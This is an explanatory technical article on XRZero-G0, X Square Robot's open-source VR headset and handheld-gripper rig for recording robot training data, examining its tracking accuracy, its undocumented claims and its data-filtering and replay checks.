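# XRZero-G0: X Square Robot's open-source system for recording robot training data without a robot

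## What was released, and the data problem it addresses

XRZero-G0 is a system for collecting robot training data without a robot. A person wears a virtual-reality headset and a backpack computer, holds a mechanical gripper in each hand, and does an ordinary task such as folding a towel. The system records camera images and the grippers' movements. Software then filters out unusable recordings, and the rest are used to train a model that controls a two-armed robot. X Square Robot, a company in Shenzhen, described the system in a paper dated 15 April 2026 and released it as open source on 10 June 2026.

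In its June announcement, X Square Robot (2026) linked to the paper, the code and a dataset of more than 2,000 hours. It said it was also giving researchers hardware designs, inspection software and training methods. *XRZero-G0* (Wang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) names three targets in its subtitle: interfaces, quality and ratios. The interface is the equipment a person wears and holds while recording. Quality means catching bad recordings before they reach training. The ratio is how many human recordings to combine with each recording made on a real robot.

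### Learning from demonstrations

Embodied AI, which controls a physical body such as a robot arm, relies heavily on imitation. The trained model, called a policy, takes in the latest camera images, and usually an instruction in words, and outputs the robot's next movements. In behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, people first record themselves performing the task many times. For each moment in the recordings, the model receives the camera images and predicts what the demonstrator did over the next stretch of time. Training adjusts the model to reduce the difference between its predictions and the recordings. With this method, nobody has to write rules for a task such as folding a towel, and the robot doesn't have to find the movements by trial and error.

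An episode is one recorded performance of a task from start to finish. In XRZero-G0, it contains the instruction, the paths of both grippers, and three video streams at 30 frames per second, one from the head and one from each wrist. Each path is a series of 6-DoF poses, which use three numbers for the gripper's position at each instant and three for its orientation. Such recordings normally also log how far the gripper's jaws are open. At this frame rate, a 30-second episode supplies 900 moments to learn from, although neighbouring moments look much alike.

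People may demonstrate the same task in different ways, and one person may vary between attempts. In *Universal Manipulation Interface*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2024) had a robot turn an espresso cup until its handle pointed left. When the handle started out pointing straight away from the robot, clockwise and anticlockwise turns worked equally well, but a model that averaged them would turn the cup neither way. They therefore used Diffusion Policy, a type of model that can represent several distinct good answers to the same situation. A handful of recordings is also rarely enough. Even this small task took 305 episodes, all from one laboratory setting.

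Language models can learn directly from web text because the next word in a sentence serves as the training target. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation*, a survey of robot data by Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026), attributes the greater difficulty of training robots to their need for data that tie what they see to physical states and actions, of which the web holds very little. An online video of someone folding a towel shows the person's hands but doesn't give their position in centimetres, and the hands have five fingers, while most robots have a two-jawed gripper.

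A vision-language-action model, or VLA, begins as a network trained on images and text from the web, from which it has learned something about what a towel looks like and what "fold" means. Further training on episodes teaches it to produce movements. Wang and colleagues tested their recordings with three VLAs: their company's own Wall-OSS, and π0 and π0.5 from the American company Physical Intelligence. All three learn movements from demonstrations that someone has to record.

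### Why recording on robots is slow and costly

The usual way to record robot training data is teleoperation, in which a person steers a real robot while a computer logs its camera images and movements. In leader-follower systems, the operator moves a second arm and the robot copies it joint by joint. In other systems, the operator moves a virtual-reality controller to set the position and orientation of the robot's gripper, and software calculates the joint angles that put the gripper there (inverse kinematics).

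The advantage of teleoperation is that the robot has already carried out every recorded action, so the data reflect its actual motor delays, friction and joint limits. But every hour of data occupies a robot, a control rig and a trained operator. Ye and colleagues also point to the work of resetting the scene after each attempt, maintaining the machines and supervising for safety.

The AgiBot World dataset gives an idea of the scale. *AgiBot World Colosseo* (Team AgiBot-World, 2025) reported 2,976.4 hours of finished recordings from 100 two-armed robots, or about 30 hours per robot. For this work, the team built a 4,000-square-metre facility with mock-ups of homes, shops, factories, restaurants and offices, and stocked it with more than 3,000 objects. Before recording a task for the dataset, operators made trial recordings to find out whether the robot could do it and to set a standard for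 later recordings. Software checked each finished recording for missing frames, and annotators then compared it with the standard and described its steps in words. The dataset contains 1,001,552 trajectories, or recorded episodes. The team gives their typical length as about 30 seconds, but its totals imply an average of just under 11.

Simple AI's *HiFi-UMI* (2026), a paper on a rival recording system, uses AgiBot World to illustrate how steeply the cost of teleoperation rises. It also cites RoboMIND, a dataset of 305 hours on four kinds of robot. Besides the recording time, each kind needed its own control hardware, built to match the arm. The recorded data is also tied to a robot's embodiment, meaning its particular body, with its own arms, joints, cameras and grippers. A log of joint angles from one embodiment is of limited use to another, so a laboratory that replaces its robots may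 have to record much of its data again.

Steering a robot is also slower than using one's hands. Chi and colleagues had the same operator collect demonstrations for 15 minutes with each of several methods, including time spent on resets and robot faults. On the cup task, the operator collected more than three times as many demonstrations with a handheld gripper as with a space mouse, a desktop knob that moves in six directions. On a task that involved tossing objects into bins, the operator completed no successful demonstrations with the space mouse. A leader arm would probably have done better, because a space mouse is awkward for steering an arm, so the threefold difference can't be generalized to all teleoperation. The tossing result is harder to attribute to the device alone, since a person steering a robot indirectly has little feel for speed and timing.

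### Recording without the robot

One way to avoid the expense of collecting data with a robot is to record it without one. The most extreme version of this approach uses plain video of people at work, which is plentiful. HumanNet, the largest collection of human video in the survey by Ye and colleagues, contains 967,000 hours, while ABC-130K, the longest real-robot collection for which they give hours, contains 3,591. But software has to reconstruct the hand movements from the video and then translate them for a machine with a different shape, and both steps introduce errors.

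Robot-free recording with instrumented tools is a middle ground between human video and teleoperation. A person does the task with their own arms but grips objects with a device that resembles the robot's gripper and logs its own motion. The recording contains explicit actions that a robot with a similar gripper can follow, but it still lacks the robot's joint angles and data on how its motors behave.

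Handheld grippers for recording robot training data existed before 2024, but people had mostly used them for grasping and slow pick-and-place tasks. That year, Chi and colleagues published the Universal Manipulation Interface (UMI), which extended the method to fast and two-handed tasks. UMI is a 3D-printed gripper with a trigger and a GoPro camera, and it weighs 780 grams. The parts for the printed gripper cost $73, and the camera and its accessories cost another $298.

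Much of the design serves to make the recorded images almost the same as those the policy later receives on the robot. The robot therefore carries the same fingers as the recording device and the same camera in the same position. A fisheye lens with a 155-degree view makes up for the lack of a camera elsewhere in the room, and small mirrors at the edges of the picture give side views that help in judging depth. Software recovers the gripper's path by combining the video with data from the GoPro's motion sensors. It uses SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping), which builds a map of the surroundings while locating the camera within it.

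UMI also describes movements in a way that does not depend on where the robot stands. If T(t) is the matrix for the gripper's pose at time t, the policy predicts T(t₀)⁻¹T(t), the future pose relative to the gripper's present pose at t₀. An instruction such as "ten centimetres forward from here, then tilt" works on any arm that can reach, whereas a position in room coordinates requires someone to align the recording's coordinates with the robot's. On the cup task, the policy succeeded in 20 of 20 attempts with relative poses and 5 of 20 with room coordinates. Chi and colleagues attributed the low score to inaccurate alignment, and noted that better alignment could in theory close the gap. The relative policy also succeeded in 18 of 20 attempts on a second make of robot arm.

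The stronger argument for recording without a robot came from a test in new places. Three people took the grippers to 30 locations, including homes, offices and restaurants, and recorded 1,400 cup demonstrations in 12 person-hours. The resulting policy succeeded in 43 of 60 attempts at two locations absent from the training data, one of them a fountain with water running over its surface. A policy trained only on the laboratory recordings failed every attempt at those two locations. The test covered one task with one kind of object, but it is good evidence that training data should come from varied surroundings, which a robot bolted to a laboratory bench cannot easily provide.

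### The weaknesses that XRZero-G0 targets

A family of devices followed UMI, and Wang and colleagues built XRZero-G0 to address three faults they saw in these devices. On interfaces, they object that most handheld devices still find their position by SLAM from camera images. The estimate drifts when the camera faces a blank wall or the scene is full of movement, which cuts long recordings short. They also say the equipment tires the operator. Simple AI's researchers list the same tracking failures, and Chi and colleagues had measured an average position error of 6.1 millimetres for a single gripper and 10.1 millimetres between a pair. XRZero-G0 uses a commercial headset for tracking. The idea was not new in 2026, since ActiveUMI had already fixed grippers to virtual-reality controllers.

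Wang and colleagues object that recordings commonly go into training without a thorough automatic inspection, so small errors in the recorded motion go unnoticed and weaken the policy. This criticism is fair but a little sweeping, since the original UMI already filtered out movements that a given robot could not perform. However, it had no routine for playing recordings back on a robot to see whether they worked, and Ye and colleagues still count the difficulty of validating recordings without a robot among the main limits of UMI-style data.

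Nobody had systematically worked out what ratio of cheap human recordings to expensive robot recordings to use. Wang and colleagues suggest about ten to one, which in their tests worked nearly as well as training on robot recordings alone. Looking for the best ratio assumes that some robot data is still necessary, which Simple AI's researchers later disputed.

### Who made it

X Square Robot has a commercial interest in the answers. In its January 2026 funding announcement, the company said it was founded in December 2023 and that its business covers models, robots and data collection (X Square Robot, 2026). Its main model is WALL-A, and it published an open version, Wall-OSS, in September 2025. It also builds two wheeled robots, the Quanta X1 and X2. The January round raised about $140 million from investors including ByteDance, and by the beginning of July the company was valued at more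 than 20 billion yuan ($2.9 billion), according to Caixin's *Chinese Startup X Square Robot Hits 20 Billion Yuan Valuation* (2026).

X Square Robot also sells the recording equipment. On 2 July, three weeks after the open-source release, X Square Robot (2026) launched a data-collection product line that includes a "Zero-G0" with the same combination of headset, two grippers and backpack. Every author of the XRZero-G0 paper is affiliated with the company, and one of the models tested is the company's own. Early press coverage did not independently check the results; The Robot Report's *Inside XRZero-G0, a new 2,000-hour open dataset for robotics research* (2026) attributes the performance figures to the company throughout. This is a reason to look closely at what each experiment compared, though it doesn't make the measurements wrong.

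### From recording to robot

Suppose someone wearing the rig folds a towel. The headset tracks both grippers while three cameras film, and the backpack computer synchronizes the video, gripper paths and instruction and sends them to a server. Software there discards badly blurred frames and thins out stretches without movement. It then converts the gripper paths into joint angles for the target robot and rejects any part that would push a joint past its limit or make the arms collide. X Square Robot's staff replay a random sample of the remaining data on the real robot. The pipeline cuts long recordings into labelled steps, and the towel episode joins the training data, which in some experiments also includes a smaller number of teleoperated episodes. The trained policy takes images from the robot's cameras and outputs gripper poses, which inverse kinematics converts into arm movements.

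## The wearable recording rig

XRZero-G0's rig uses a PICO 4, a commercial headset that tracks its own position and that of two handheld controllers. Games normally use this tracking to draw the player's hands in the right place. Wang and colleagues attach a controller rigidly to each gripper so that the headset tracks the grippers.

### Three views of the task

The headset has its own tracking cameras. PICO's specifications for the Enterprise version list four monochrome fisheye cameras with a 157-degree horizontal view, running at 60 frames per second. The training images come from an adjustable colour camera at the operator's head and one camera at each wrist. Wang and colleagues don't give the make, lens or resolution of any of these three cameras.

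A wrist camera gives the close view of the fingers and object that a robot needs for the last few centimetres of a grasp, but its view is easily blocked. When one hand lifts the corner of a towel, the cloth can fill that wrist's picture and hide the other corners. A head camera still shows the table, the rest of the towel and the other gripper. The wrist pictures are useful when something blocks the head camera's view of the fingers, such as a forearm or the side of a box.

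In its June announcement, X Square Robot gave another reason for the head camera. Robots commonly have both head and wrist cameras, while most robot-free systems record only wrist views. A policy trained on wrist views alone has no examples of what the robot's head camera will show. Two earlier systems, MV-UMI and ActiveUMI, also record three views, according to Wang and colleagues' comparison table.

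Wang and colleagues did not train a policy without the head view for comparison, so how much it adds is unknown. Some tasks can be done without it. *YUBI* (Ohkawa, Arima and colleagues, 2026) describes a rival gripper system from Japan's AI Robot Association and Toyota, which was tested with policies running on robots that had only wrist cameras. One such policy put a ball in a basket in 20 of 20 attempts and stacked cups into a pyramid in 13 of 20, but it sorted small gripper parts in only 2 of 20. The team didn't try the same tasks with a head camera, so the low score may have had other causes.

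### The grippers and the backpack

The rig comes with two kinds of gripper. Wang and colleagues intend the H-shaped one, which the operator presses to close, for quick grasps of larger objects. The G-shaped one is for finer work, and the operator's fingers move its jaws directly. The two robots in their experiments used the same grippers as the rig, an approach UMI also took. A policy must learn when to open and close the jaws, but the hardware description doesn't include a sensor that measures their opening. The YUBI gripper has a magnetic encoder that does this 100 times a second.

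Wang and colleagues did not compare their two grippers with each other or with a third. The closest evidence for a finger-driven design is a test by Ohkawa and colleagues, whose gripper, YUBI, also follows the thumb and fingers directly. Ten people who had used neither device picked up hex nuts and dropped them in a tray, using both YUBI and the original UMI, which has a pistol grip and a trigger. Each person made five attempts at each size. With large nuts (M8 and M10), people succeeded in at least 94% of attempts with either device. With the smallest, M3, they succeeded in 44% of attempts with YUBI and 14% with UMI. In a separate test, people were also faster with YUBI on all five everyday tasks. But YUBI has slimmer fingertips as well as a different grip, so the nut test can't show which of the two made the difference, and it is weak evidence of how well the G gripper in particular is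 made.

The operator carries the computer as well, in the backpack, so the rig can go wherever a person can walk.

Wang and colleagues also calibrate the distance between the two grippers to match the distance between the robot's arms. They don't describe the procedure, but the match presumably applies to a reference position, such as the start of a recording, because a person's hands move freely during a task. With equal spacing at the start, both paths can stay as the operator made them. If the grippers started 30 centimetres apart and the robot's started 50 centimetres apart, software could shift each path outward by 10 centimetres, but the robot's grippers would then miss the sides of any box that the operator had held between both hands. A robot with different spacing would need a new calibration or some other conversion.

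### Camera tracking and drift

The original UMI gripper locates itself by SLAM, using its wrist camera. The software picks out distinctive points, such as the corners of objects, and follows them from frame to frame. It calculates how the camera moved and where the points lie in space from the way they shift, then uses the points as a map for locating the next frames. Every estimate contains a small error, and these errors can accumulate, which is called drift. If each frame added a tenth of a millimetre in the same direction, the path would be 9 centimetres off after half a minute at 30 frames per second. The software can correct drift when the camera returns to a place already on the map, if enough of it is visible.

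A wrist is a poor position for this kind of camera. In *Towards Accurate End-Effector Localization for UMI-Style Robotic Manipulation Teaching*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that hands and objects cover the lens, that the points the software tracks leave the picture just as the gripper reaches an object, and that slow movements can prevent the software from starting up properly. To measure the effect, they had a humanoid robot carry cameras through 15 tabletop tasks and used the robot's own joint readings as the reference. Tracking with a fisheye camera and motion sensors produced errors of centimetres. Adding printed markers on the table to the calculation reduced the error to millimetres. For recording at a fixed table, markers are therefore a cheap alternative to a headset, but they are inconvenient for someone who wants to record in 30 different kitchens.

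### Why Wang and colleagues chose a headset

A headset with inside-out tracking uses outward-facing cameras, so it doesn't need base stations in the room. Wang and colleagues chose this type of headset to reduce drift and to get the positions of both grippers in one set of coordinates.

They are only partly right to present this as a move away from visual SLAM, because current headsets also use SLAM. As Hu, Du and colleagues (2025) explain in *XR Reality Check*, these headsets use cameras and motion sensors to estimate their own movement while reconstructing their surroundings. The headset's advantage is that it does SLAM under better conditions, since its four wide-angle cameras film the room from head height while the hands are busy with an object.

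To locate the grippers, the headset must also track the controllers. The retailer Plonter lists infrared tracking with 20 sensors for the PICO 4's controllers, which weigh 180 grams each. According to Ohkawa and colleagues, who use the Meta Quest 3S, that headset's cameras detect a pattern of infrared lights on the controller, and software combines the pattern with readings from the controller's motion sensor. The lights are just as visible against a blank wall, so the headset doesn't rely on the room's texture to locate the gripper relative to itself, though it does to track its own position.

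Hu and colleagues measured that dependence by mounting up to three devices at a time on one person's head and comparing their output with that of a motion-capture system, which follows reflective markers with fixed cameras and is accurate to about a millimetre. Across five devices and 16 scenarios, errors ranged from less than a centimetre to more than 10 centimetres. In surroundings without visual features, the error of a single device rose by up to 101%. None of the five was a PICO, and the test covered headsets rather than controllers, so the figures don't apply directly to XRZero-G0. They still seem inconsistent with Wang and colleagues' statement that their rig records without interruption "regardless of environmental constraints".

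Unlike a wrist camera, a headset must also keep the controllers in view. Ohkawa and colleagues found that the Quest can briefly lose a controller when the operator bends a wrist inward and hides its lights. Reaching deep into a cupboard would probably have the same effect. Wang and colleagues chose the controller's position and angle on the gripper after trying several, which should reduce the problem, but they published no results from those trials.

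### From the controller to a robot movement

The headset gives the pose of the controller, while the robot needs the pose of the gripper's tip, the point between its fingers. Wang and colleagues don't write out the conversion, but the standard one is short. Let T_AB be the 4 × 4 matrix that holds the position and orientation of B in the coordinates of A. With W for the room, H for the headset, C for the controller and G for the gripper's tip, the pose of the tip at time t is

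T_WG(t) = T_WH(t) · T_HC(t) · T_CG

The first matrix comes from the headset's SLAM and the second from the infrared lights. Together they give the controller's pose in the room, T_WC(t). The last matrix, T_CG, is the transform from the controller to the tip. It stays constant because the controller can't move on the gripper, so one careful measurement is enough.

A policy that uses relative poses, as UMI's does, learns T_WG(t₀)⁻¹ · T_WG(t), the movement from the present time t₀ to a later time t. This removes some tracking errors. If the headset's map is off by a constant 2 centimetres, the error affects both poses and cancels. Only the change in error during the predicted movement remains, and in YUBI that movement lasts about a second. Slow drift over a ten-minute recording is therefore much less harmful than a sudden jump.

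When the headset observes both controllers at the same moment, its own pose also cancels out of the position of one gripper relative to the other. *HiFi-UMI*, a paper from Simple AI, describes this as an advantage of headset systems, although Simple AI's own device tracks with stereo head cameras and processes the video afterwards. With a SLAM camera on each wrist, by contrast, the software has to place two separately tracked cameras on a common map.

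An error in T_CG does not cancel out. If the measured angle between the controller and the gripper is off by one degree, every recording from that gripper contains that error.

### How small errors grow

The position of the tip is p_G = p_C + R_C · d, where p_C is the controller's position, R_C its orientation and d the offset from the controller to the tip. The longer the offset, the more an orientation error shifts the tip's calculated position. Wang and colleagues don't publish the offset's length, but 15 centimetres is reasonable for a handheld gripper. At that length, an orientation error of one degree shifts the calculated position by 150 mm × tan(1°), or 2.6 millimetres, even when the controller's position is exact.

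Wang and colleagues report that the rig measures position to within 4 millimetres. If that figure describes the controller, the one-degree error could bring the total error at the tip to 6.6 millimetres when both errors point the same way. If the errors are independent, they would typically combine to about 4.8 millimetres, the square root of the sum of their squares.

Timing has a larger effect when the hand moves fast. At half a metre per second, a hand covers 5 millimetres in 10 milliseconds, so a 10-millisecond mismatch between picture and pose causes an error larger than the whole 4 millimetres. If the recorded poses run 10 milliseconds ahead of the video as an operator reaches for a cup, each picture shows the gripper 5 millimetres further from the cup than the matching pose does, and the policy learns to move 5 millimetres too little. People slow down before they touch things, and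 at 5 centimetres per second the same delay causes an error of only half a millimetre.

Video at 30 frames per second has 33 milliseconds between frames, and the headset supplies poses on a separate schedule, so the backpack computer has to find or calculate the pose for each frame. Wang and colleagues call this "hardware-level synchronization", but they describe matching the streams after they arrive. Simple AI's researchers classify it as software alignment, whereas their own device uses a shared electrical trigger. Software alignment can be good enough if the delays are steady and someone has measured them. Wang and colleagues don't report the remaining timing error, so readers can't tell whether it is closer to 1 millisecond or 20.

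### The 4-millimetre claim

Wang and colleagues give the figure of 4 millimetres or better in a table comparing XRZero-G0 with eleven other systems, and describe it as the highest accuracy of them all. The margin is small, since the table lists about 4 millimetres for ActiveUMI, which also tracks with a headset. It lists about 10 millimetres for the original UMI. That is close to the error Chi and colleagues found in the position of one gripper relative to another, but they measured 6.1 millimetres for a single gripper. The table may therefore compare two different quantities.

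Wang and colleagues do not say how they measured their own figure of 4 millimetres, so it is best read as a manufacturer's specification. They name no reference instrument, test movements or number of trials. It isn't clear whether the figure is an average or a maximum, or whether it applies to the controller or to the gripper's tip.

The difference between 4 and 8 millimetres matters only for some tasks. Zhang and colleagues note that a robot carrying an object through free space may tolerate an error of a centimetre or more, while insertion, stacking and sustained contact can fail with an error of a few millimetres. Either figure would probably be accurate enough for folding a towel.

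### A motion-capture test of a similar design

Ohkawa and colleagues ran a kind of test that the XRZero-G0 paper lacks, using their own grippers with Quest 3S controllers. One operator did five household tasks, such as wiping a cutting board, opening a bottle and erasing a whiteboard, in a room with a motion-capture system. The operator wore the headset on the chest, so it moved with the body much as it would on the head. They made three recordings of about two and a half minutes each. They also calculated the grippers' paths from the wrist-camera video in the same recordings, using ORB-SLAM3, which the original UMI also used.

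| Measure | Quest controllers | Wrist-camera SLAM |
|---|---|---|
| Mean position error, left / right | 5.3 / 6.5 mm | 15.8 / 10.4 mm |
| Position error of a movement over 0.1 seconds | 0.8–1.0 mm | 3.4–3.8 mm |
| Position error of a movement over 1 second | 3.9–4.7 mm | 8.2–9.1 mm |
| Position error of one gripper relative to the other | 11.4 mm | 29.5 mm |
| Share of frames with a pose | 99–100% | 85–87% |
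| Share of frames within 10 mm, left / right | 92 / 87% | 51 / 59% |

The results support the choice of a headset. The difference in missing poses may matter even more than the difference in accuracy, because a recording with a long gap is useless even if the rest is good. With SLAM, the longest loss of tracking in each run averaged 8 to 11 seconds. The comparison is a little unfair to UMI, whose camera has a motion sensor that YUBI's wrist camera lacks. On the other hand, Ohkawa and colleagues used the Quest's measurements to help build the SLAM maps. With the best of the three maps, SLAM came close to the Quest's accuracy.

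The results also suggest that 4 millimetres is an optimistic upper limit for this type of tracking. The Quest's median position error was 4.6 millimetres on the left and 4.9 on the right. Ohkawa and colleagues measured this at the tracked body of the gripper, after aligning each recording with the motion-capture data, which removes any constant offset. The mean orientation error was 1.16 degrees on the left and 1.12 on the right, which would add about 3 millimetres of error at a tip 15 centimetres away.

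Orientation error probably also accounts for much of the 11.4-millimetre error between the two grippers. The software uses the left gripper's orientation to place the right gripper relative to it, so the effect of an orientation error grows with the distance between the hands. At 40 centimetres, an error of 1.2 degrees shifts the right gripper's calculated position by more than 8 millimetres. The headset's own error cancels here, as described above, but the orientation error does not, and it affects the tasks in which two hands have to meet.

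At one point, while the operator was placing fruit on a plate, the Quest's position reading for the right gripper was off by up to 129 millimetres for about 3.6 seconds, but the headset still marked the controller as tracked. A check that relies on the headset's own status signal would have missed this error. Leaving out those seconds would have cut the right gripper's mean error in one comparison from 6.6 to 4.6 millimetres.

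The PICO 4 may do better or worse than the Quest 3S, and the test had only one operator and one room. It is still a better guide to what such a rig can do than a figure given without a method. Someone planning to use XRZero-G0 recordings for precise work should allow for fingertip errors nearer to 5 or 10 millimetres than to 4.

### Touch and sound

In Wang and colleagues' comparison table, XRZero-G0 is the only system with ticks for vision, touch and sound. X Square Robot's June announcement also describes the dataset as "spanning vision, tactile, and audio modalities". But the paper's hardware section, which covers the headset, cameras, controllers, grippers and computer in some detail, mentions no touch sensor or microphone. Wang and colleagues list the data streams that go to a policy as images, instructions and gripper paths.

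"Tactile integration" appears in a heading in the paper's future work section, but the paragraph below it discusses only the weight of the computer. The caption of the comparison table mentions being able to handle several kinds of data, so the ticks might mean that the rig could accept touch and sound sensors if someone added them. Sound would be easy to add because VR headsets normally have microphones, but touch would require sensors in the gripper's fingers.

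At its July product launch, X Square Robot said that a newer model, the Zero-G1, captures touch and sound, but mentioned neither in its entry for the Zero-G0. According to the published description, XRZero-G0 records video and movement.

### Comfort over a long session

Wang and colleagues conclude that their design "minimized operator fatigue", but they report no measurement of fatigue. They acknowledge that the weight of the backpack computer still limits very long recording sessions, and they plan to replace it with lighter boards. They don't give the weight of the backpack or the grippers. The headset weighs 591 grams according to PICO's specifications, and each hand holds a 180-gram controller in addition to the gripper.

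Ohkawa and colleagues thought the headset was a bigger problem than the computer. They argue that wearing one strains the neck and shortens sessions, and cite Meta's safety guidance, which they say allows up to 30 minutes of continuous use. For work at a table, they therefore mounted the headset on a fixed frame above the desk, where it can track the controllers. They also cut the weight in each hand to 319 grams, including the 119-gram controller. That is less than half the weight of the original UMI gripper, and they say UMI-style grippers with a VR controller attached weigh more than 900 grams.

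They didn't measure neck strain either, so the only support for the frame is common sense and the manufacturer's guidance. The frame is sensible for people who record at a desk all day, but they can't move away from the desk while using it. For recording around a home, Ohkawa and colleagues strap the headset to the operator's chest and put a laptop in a shoulder bag. This spares the neck, but the operator still has to carry the laptop. X Square Robot has since removed the backpack from the Zero-G1, which consists of a headband and two grippers.

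## How recordings are checked before training

Wang and colleagues check recordings in four steps. They filter the video, convert the grippers' paths into joint angles, replay a sample on a real robot, and add labels.

### Blurred and motionless frames

People often move faster than robots can, and fast movement blurs the video. If a gripper moves at one metre per second and the camera's shutter stays open for 10 milliseconds, the gripper travels a centimetre during the exposure. Its fingertips then look smeared in the head camera's picture. The inspection software rates the quality of each picture and discards the badly blurred ones.

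Discarding frames can make movements look faster than they were. If the software dropped three frames in a row and treated the frames on either side as consecutive, the gripper would appear to move four times as fast as it did. Keeping the original timestamps avoids this, but Wang and colleagues don't describe how they handle the gaps.

Motionless frames cause a different problem. If the operator stops for three seconds to decide which corner of the towel to pick up, the recording gains 90 nearly identical pictures, all paired with the action of staying still. A policy trained on them may stop at the same point, and it may never start again because the picture doesn't change while the robot stands still. The software therefore keeps only some of the frames in which the gripper's position barely changes.

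This rule could also thin out useful frames, because a gripper stays in place while its jaws close on the cloth, and almost in place while the wrist turns to pour from a cup. Wang and colleagues define stillness by position and mention no exception for turning or grasping. They also give no thresholds for blur or stillness.

### From a hand path to joint angles

Next, the software converts the path of each gripper into movements of the target robot. It needs the robot's URDF, a standard file that describes the robot's parts, how the joints connect them and how far each joint can move. Let f(q) be the gripper pose that results from a set of joint angles q. For each recorded pose T, inverse kinematics (IK) searches for angles that satisfy

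f(q) = T, with q_min ≤ q ≤ q_max

where q_min and q_max are the joints' limits. If an operator rolls a wrist and shoulder together to turn a towel over, the robot's wrist joint may reach the end of its range halfway through, and no solution exists for the rest of the turn.

A solution can be unusable because it would make the robot collide with itself. For example, when an operator crosses both hands to swap the corners of a towel, the robot's forearms may collide if it copies the motion, because they are thicker than the operator's. The software tests for such self-collisions and removes the segments that contain them.

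It also removes segments that run into singularities, postures in which an arm can't move its gripper in some direction. The simplest example is an arm stretched out straight. If an arm with two 30-centimetre links pulls its gripper straight back towards the shoulder at 20 centimetres per second, its elbow has to turn at about 54 degrees per second when bent at a right angle, but at about 875 degrees per second when only 5 degrees from straight. Few robot joints can turn that fast.

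Joint speed can be a problem even far from a singularity. When a person tosses a block into a bin, the robot may be able to reach every pose in the throw but not move between them fast enough. *FeasibleCap* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a pose as feasible only if IK finds a solution, no joint has to exceed its maximum speed to get there from the previous frames, and the arm doesn't hit itself. Wang and colleagues don't list joint speed among their checks.

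Removing a segment keeps the rest of the episode but leaves a gap. If the software cuts the moment when two corners of the towel meet, the remaining clips show an open towel and then a folded one. In *Spatial-UMI-Dream*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) drop the whole episode instead. They discarded one folding demonstration because a pose partway through exceeded the robot's limits. They also drop any episode in which speed, acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) goes above the 99th percentile for the dataset. Because that threshold is relative to the dataset, the rule removes some episodes even when all the recordings are smooth.

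### What inverse kinematics misses

IK tests whether an arm can reach a pose, without taking the towel into account. If a tracking error shifts the recorded path 2 centimetres to the left, the robot can probably reach the shifted path just as easily, but its jaws will close beside the towel. IK also doesn't test whether a grasp is firm enough to lift a full cup.

Replaying the joint angles in a simple simulation doesn't necessarily help. In *Human Demonstrations as Post-Training Data for Any Robot Body*, Kallakuri (2026) tested phone recordings of people handling objects by attaching the simulated object to the robot's gripper for as long as the person had held the real one. Kallakuri acknowledges that in such a test "an arm holding nothing can still score well".

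Results on a real robot suggest that an IK filter helps only a little by itself. *PhysV2A* (2026) describes a method that turns videos into robot motions by generating many candidate grasps and choosing one. The robot succeeded in 45 of 80 attempts without IK filtering and in 51 with it. Adding tests for joint limits, sudden jumps between solutions and nearness to singularities raised the number of successes to 60. The filter and added tests selected motions to perform, not recordings to train on, so these results are only indirect evidence about XRZero-G0.

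The same experiments show why the whole path needs checking. For putting a book on a shelf, 15 of 50 candidates passed the IK check at the start of the motion and 13 of those also passed at the end, but only 5 passed along the full path.

An IK check can also reject recordings that the robot can replay successfully. In a test by Yin and colleagues, people recorded ten pick-and-place demonstrations without any feedback about the robot's limits. On average, the check flagged 83% of the frames for breaking at least one limit, yet the robot completed the task in 8 of 10 replays. The mismatch could be because the check assumed a particular position for the robot's base while the replay started from wherever the gripper was, or because the replay software capped the speed.

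### Different robots have different limits

A path that one robot can follow may be impossible for another. Kallakuri tried to fit 42 recordings to eight robots, though not every recording to every robot. A Fanuc industrial arm passed in 11 of 17 cases, while a myCobot, a small arm with a reach of 30 centimetres, passed in 2 of 19. A humanoid robot may also be unable to copy a person's movements. In *HuMI* (2026), a study of recording for humanoid robots, 14 of 20 demonstrations of picking something up while kneeling on one knee contained poses that the target robot couldn't reach or that made it collide with itself.

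Similar arms share more of their range. Yin and colleagues collected demonstrations under the limits of a Franka arm and replayed them on a Realman arm, which also has seven joints. The Realman arm succeeded in 7 of 10 replays, compared with 8 of 10 for demonstrations collected under its own limits.

The position of the robot's base also affects which grasps it can reach. In *OmniDex* (2026), a Franka arm could reach between 83.75% and 87.98% of computer-generated grasps, depending on which of five positions its base was in. This variation is small, but moving the base far from the table would have a larger effect.

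The result of IK validation therefore depends on the recording, the robot and where the robot is placed. Wang and colleagues don't say which robot's limits they applied to the released dataset. A laboratory with different arms should run the check again on its own URDF, but it can't recover segments that the original check removed.

### Replay on a real robot

The replay step can catch a missed grasp. For each category of task, X Square Robot's staff randomly pick some of the filtered recordings and have the two-armed robot repeat them. The robot works open-loop, meaning it follows the recorded poses without using its cameras to correct itself. If it completes the task, the recording counts as valid.

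This test is demanding, but a failure doesn't always mean the recording is bad. Someone has to put the towel back where it lay during the demonstration, and even a perfect recording may fail if the towel is 2 centimetres off. A trained policy could use its cameras to correct for the difference.

Replaying a random sample gives an estimate of the failure rate in the category, but it can't show that every recording outside the sample is executable. Wang and colleagues therefore overstate what the replays achieve when they say they ensure that "the remaining dataset is fundamentally executable".

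Even a perfect sample leaves room for many bad recordings. If a share p of the recordings would fail, the chance of seeing no failures in n random replays is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 30 replays, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, by an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 replays without a failure. If 17 of 20 replays succeed (85%), the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 64% to 95%.

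Wang and colleagues don't report how many recordings they replayed or how many categories they used. Replaying 30 recordings for each of the dataset's 3,000 tasks would mean 90,000 replays, or 1,500 hours of robot time at one minute per replay, so they probably used much broader categories or much smaller samples. They also don't explain what happens when a replay fails. Rejecting or rechecking the whole category would address similar bad recordings outside the sample, but removing only the failed one would not.

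### Cutting and labelling

The last step divides long recordings into short ones and labels each one in words. A recording of someone tidying a desk might become "pick up the pen", "put the pen in the cup" and "close the notebook". The labels also name the objects and mark key moments, such as the frame in which the gripper closes.

A recording of a good movement can still be bad training data if its label is wrong. If the label is "fold the left side" but the operator folds the right, the policy learns to connect the instruction with the wrong action. If the boundary between two actions is marked a second late, the start of the second action gets the first action's label.

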